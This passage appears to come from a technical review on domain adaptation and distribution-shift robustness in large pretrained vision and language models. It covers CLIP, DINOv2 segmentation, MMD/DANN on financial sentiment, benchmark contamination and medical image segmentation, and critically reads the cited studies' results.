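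Most ImageNet networks lose about 12 points on ImageNetV2, while CLIP loses about 6. CLIP differed from earlier networks in several ways, so *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested five possible causes of the smaller drop: the amount of data, its variety, captions in training, text prompts at test time, and the contrastive loss.

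To isolate the effect of captions, they recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet images. They trained one network on the images and text, as CLIP does, and another on the same images with ordinary class labels. The network trained with captions stayed roughly on the line for ImageNet networks. In the reverse experiment, they pretrained a network on 15 million varied Flickr photos without their captions, then fine-tuned it on class names found in those captions by simple text matching. This matched CLIP-style training without any language model. Earlier work had shown that randomly discarding training images lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged, which rules out size alone as the explanation and leaves variety as the main cause. Captions matter indirectly, because they make it possible to train on varied images that nobody has sorted into classes.

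*When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) supports most of this. Adding more visual styles to the training data also made ordinary classifiers more robust, but CLIP kept a small advantage, perhaps because captions contain more detail than class names.

*Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) points out that the measure normally relies on a single in-distribution test set, usually ImageNet. This is a weakness because ImageNet matches the training distribution of a network trained on ImageNet but not that of one trained on web photos. Part of CLIP's smaller drop may therefore reflect the lack of this initial advantage on ImageNet.

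### Has the network generalised, or has it seen the target?

Varied pretraining data may help simply because it includes the target domain. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) calls this domain contamination. An earlier study removed near-copies of test images from CLIP's training data and found that CLIP still did well on sketches and paintings. But at least 6.4% of the remaining images, about 11 million, were drawings, paintings or similar renditions.

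Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained a classifier to separate photographs from renditions, used it to build a set of 57 million photographs, and trained a CLIP network from scratch on that set. They compared this network with CLIP networks trained on equally large mixed sets. The table gives percent accuracy on test sets they cleaned in the same way.

| Pretraining images | Photographs | Renditions |
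|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Random web images | 37.0 | 39.6 |

Without renditions in pretraining, CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on them. The proportion lost hardly changed between 4 million and 57 million training images, so nothing suggests that more photographs would have closed the gap, although commonly used CLIP networks train on far more images. More photographs did help a little, in that networks trained on more of them needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy.

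CLIP may classify sketches well because it generalises to them or because it was trained on millions of them. The reason doesn't matter to someone who only needs to classify sketches, but it does matter when the target images are rare on the web. For example, a city that installs thermal cameras can't infer much from CLIP's success with sketches about how well it will classify thermal images.

The network must also have learned what the similar images in its pretraining data show. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, measured this by the similarity between CLIP's vectors for an image and for its correct label, before any fine-tuning. This similarity predicted accuracy after fine-tuning much better than whether the pretraining data contained a similar image. They took five domain generalisation datasets and removed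 images with very low similarity to their labels, many of which were mislabelled, and images with very high similarity, which often had the label written in the picture. They then split the remaining images at a similarity of 0.21. The table gives accuracy in percent. CLIPood is a fine-tuning method that keeps the weights and outputs close to those of the original CLIP.

| Method | Well-learned images | Poorly learned images | Camera traps, all images |
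|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 79.0 | 48.1 | 33.2 |
| Source-only fine-tuning | 71.1 | 47.0 | 39.0 |
| CORAL | 70.6 | 45.8 | 39.6 |
| CLIPood | 84.7 | 57.1 | 58.5 |
| Training that includes the target domain | 91.0 | 75.8 | 92.4 |

Poorly learned images are partly difficult in themselves, often because the object is small, and even a model trained on the target domain scores 15 points lower on them. CLIPood scores 28 points lower, so difficulty explains only part of its drop. Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly exploit what pretraining supplied and learn little new from the source. On camera traps, the best of these methods still trails training on the target by 34 points. The results therefore show that pretraining leaves room for adaptation, but they don't test whether adaptation would close the gap, because none of the methods uses unlabelled target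 images.

### Driving scenes

*What is the Added Value of UDA in the VFM Era?* (Englert, Kerssies and Dubbelman, 2025) tests whether unsupervised domain adaptation (UDA) still helps a vision foundation model (VFM). The task is semantic segmentation, which assigns every pixel of a street scene to a class such as road, car or pedestrian. The score is mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, it divides the number of pixels in both the predicted and the true region by the number in either, then averages over the classes. If a pedestrian covers 80 pixels and the network marks 90, of which 70 are correct, the union is $80 + 90 - 70 = 100$ pixels and the intersection over union is 70%.

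All the networks started from DINOv2, a vision transformer pretrained on 142 million images without labels. The target was Cityscapes. Source-only fine-tuning used labelled images from other datasets, either synthetic (GTA5, which comes from a video game, SYNTHIA, UrbanSyn and SynScapes) or real (BDD, Vistas and ACDC). The adaptation method also trained on unlabelled Cityscapes images. It used pseudo-labels from a slowly updated teacher, a loss that requires the same predictions when parts of an image are hidden, and a penalty for drifting from the pretrained features.

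| Labelled source data | Source-only (mIoU) | With adaptation (mIoU) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTA5 | 71.8 | 79.8 | 8.0 |
| GTA5, SYNTHIA, SynScapes | 75.9 | 80.8 | 4.9 |
| GTA5, SYNTHIA, UrbanSyn | 79.7 | 81.5 | 1.8 |
| BDD | 77.7 | 80.3 | 2.6 |
| BDD, Vistas, ACDC | 83.0 | 82.7 | −0.3 |
| GTA5, SYNTHIA, UrbanSyn, then 186 Cityscapes labels | 83.0 | 85.1 | 2.1 |
| BDD, Vistas, ACDC, then 186 Cityscapes labels | 83.5 | 84.7 | 1.2 |

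With better synthetic data, the gain from adaptation fell from 8 points to about 2, and with varied real data it disappeared. With 186 labelled target images, one sixteenth of the Cityscapes labels, adaptation reached 85.1 from synthetic data and 84.7 from real data. Both results matched training with all the labels. But starting from the stronger synthetic data, the 186 labels alone added 3.3 points, more than the 1.8 added by adaptation alone.

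Englert and colleagues doubt that gains of this size justify the extra complexity in mainstream driving, where varied labelled data exist. But their results also give a good reason to adapt, which is that it protects against a poor choice of synthetic data. Replacing UrbanSyn with SynScapes lowered the score of source-only fine-tuning by 3.8 points but that of the adapted network by only 0.7, and with more varied unlabelled images the adapted network's lead grew to 6.3 points. This protection is useful because developers without target labels can't easily tell which synthetic dataset is better.

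On WildDash2, a set of difficult scenes that none of the networks trained on, adaptation raised the score in every comparison. The gain was 0.8 points where adaptation had slightly lowered the Cityscapes score.

The study changes the source data and keeps the pretrained network fixed, so it can't show that pretraining shrank the gains. *Exploring the Benefits of Vision Foundation Models for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Englert, Piva and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence because it varies the size of the network. With a large DINOv2, adaptation between two real datasets improved only slightly on source-only training. Both studies use self-training, and neither tests whether the MMD or a domain discriminator would help such a network.

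### Film reviews and financial news

Tran, Lahni and colleagues (July 2026), in *Is Domain Adaptation Always Helpful?*, tested MMD and DANN on top of large pretrained models. They froze several language models, used them to turn texts into vectors, and trained a small network on the vectors to tell positive texts from negative ones. The labelled source data were Yelp and Amazon reviews, and the targets were film reviews and sentences from financial news.

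Adaptation gave no useful improvement on film reviews. No combination of losses raised any model's macro F1 score by more than 0.003, and some lowered it by as much as 0.028. (The paper's text puts all the differences within 0.006, but its own figures contradict this.) Reviewers praise and criticize films and products in much the same words, so there was little distribution shift to correct.

Results on financial news were very different. The table shows macro F1 for three sizes of Qwen3-Embedding, a general-purpose model, and for FinBERT, a small model trained further on financial text. The contrastive loss pulls together source texts that have the same label and uses no target data.

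| Losses added | Qwen, 0.6 billion weights | Qwen, 4 billion | Qwen, 8 billion | FinBERT, 0.11 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.309 | 0.632 | 0.421 | 0.902 |
| DANN | 0.389 | 0.708 | 0.428 | 0.796 |
| MMD | 0.442 | 0.728 | 0.331 | 0.923 |
| Contrastive | 0.549 | 0.613 | 0.399 | 0.978 |
| DANN and MMD | 0.637 | 0.665 | 0.412 | 0.891 |
| All of these | 0.537 | 0.689 | 0.428 | 0.763 |

For the smallest model, DANN and MMD together raised the score from 0.309 to 0.637. For FinBERT, DANN lowered it from 0.902 to 0.796. Tran and colleagues suggest that alignment helps when the frozen model doesn't cover the target, and that DANN does harm when the model already covers it. This is plausible because some phrases indicate both domain and sentiment. "Raised its guidance", for example, almost never occurs in a restaurant review, so it identifies the text as financial as well as showing that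 the news is good. Training a network to hide the domain can make it discard the phrase, and the sentiment with it.

The evidence is thin, however. The financial test has only 93 sentences, so FinBERT's fall amounts to about ten of them. Most results come from a single run. Tran and colleagues did repeat runs for the largest model, and the standard deviation was as high as 0.118. They also adapted the models to the unlabeled test sentences before scoring them on those same sentences.

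The largest model's results are hard to reconcile. With all three losses, it scored 0.428 in the table but 0.944 in the main experiment, where it adapted to film reviews first and financial news second. Tran and colleagues suspect that the order of training caused the difference, but they did not test this.

The smallest model's starting score of 0.309 is also suspiciously low. About 61% of the financial sentences are positive, so a classifier that labeled every sentence positive would score 0.38. The unadapted network probably put nearly every sentence in the negative class. If so, much of the gain came from correcting a badly placed decision boundary, and the contrastive loss achieved most of that gain (0.549) without any alignment.

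### How contamination clouds the comparison

Tran and colleagues warn that the web text used for pretraining may include the test sentences, possibly with their labels, because film-review and financial-news benchmarks have been public for over a decade. A high score without adaptation could then come from memorization, a problem that affects this whole line of research.

Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 40% of a public benchmark and gets 83% of the rest right. Its score is $0.4 \times 100\% + 0.6 \times 83\% = 89.8\%$. If adaptation raises its accuracy on the unfamiliar 60% from 83% to 88%, the score rises by only 3 points. On an unseen private collection, accuracy would rise by 5 points, from 83% to 88%. The public benchmark therefore overstates the model's accuracy on new data and understates the benefit of adaptation.

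It can also distort comparisons between models. Larger models generally memorise more, so a finding that small models gain from adaptation and large ones do not may partly reflect differences in memorisation. Using a single family of models, as Tran and colleagues did, removes differences in design but does not remove this effect. FinBERT raises a more specific concern because its original developer also fine-tuned it on Financial PhraseBank, the source of the 93 sentences. If Tran and colleagues used that version, its score of 0.902 is weak evidence of the value of financial pretraining.

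*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) suggests that overlap between training and test data may explain why CLIP does well on natural shifts but not on synthetic ones. The researchers searched Google Images with pictures from ImageNetV2 and found very similar or identical ones online. CLIP could therefore have seen these images during pretraining, but the search doesn't confirm that it did.

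Memorised answers and domain contamination should be handled differently. A fair test must exclude memorised answers, because they are no use to a city with new footage. Domain contamination, in this case familiarity with night roads, is what the city wants from pretraining. It misleads only when someone takes the model's results on night roads as evidence about domains it hasn't seen.

### Where large models still need help

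Adaptation is most likely to still help in domains that are rare in the pretraining data. OpenAI's *CLIP* reports poor results on images outside the pretraining data. On handwritten digits, for example, CLIP scored 88% without fine-tuning, compared with 99.75% for people. Medical images are a more important case. *FAN-LoRA* (2026) reports that the Segment Anything Model, a general-purpose segmentation network, has large performance gaps on medical images without tuning and improves substantially after fine-tuning on medical data.

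Kutlusan and Li (2026), in *Medical Image Segmentation*, asked whether adapting a general model beats training a specialised one from scratch. They fine-tuned the smallest DINOv2, which was pretrained without segmentation labels, to outline polyps in colonoscopy images, tumours in breast ultrasound and lesions in skin photographs, using between 479 and 2,075 training images. It outperformed both specialised networks on all eight external test sets, including the five that are fully independent. Of the other three, one repeats images from another test set and two come from the same archive as the training data.

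When trained on all the training data, the specialised networks were about as accurate as DINOv2 on new images from the training sources. They also drew boundaries more precisely and missed small lesions less often. DINOv2's advantage was therefore in coping with shift, which broad pretraining should provide.

Pretraining was not sufficient, though. When Kutlusan and Li froze DINOv2 and trained only a small head, it did worse than when they also tuned the bias terms, the constants that each layer adds to its output. Tuning these terms brought most of the available benefit for polyps and breast tumours. LoRA, with 2.7% of the weights, did at least as well as full fine-tuning on all five polyp test sets. How much of the network needed to change depended more on the type of image than on the fine-tuning method.

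This differs from adaptation with DANN or the MMD because it uses labels for the task and no data from the hospitals where the model will be used. For language models, the term "adaptation" is broader still. Yang and colleagues include retrieval, which looks up relevant documents and adds them to the input, and test-time training, which updates the model on the inputs it receives after deployment. A hospital could use either to add knowledge the model did not learn in pretraining.

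Training on labels from one hospital doesn't guarantee good results at another. *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization* (2026) fine-tuned a biomedical foundation model in the ordinary way, once in full and once with its encoder frozen. On every dataset, both versions did significantly worse under shift than the paper's own method, which trains on the same model's frozen features. Gardès and colleagues' satellite-image results with DINOv3 showed that unlabelled target data can still help a strong network.
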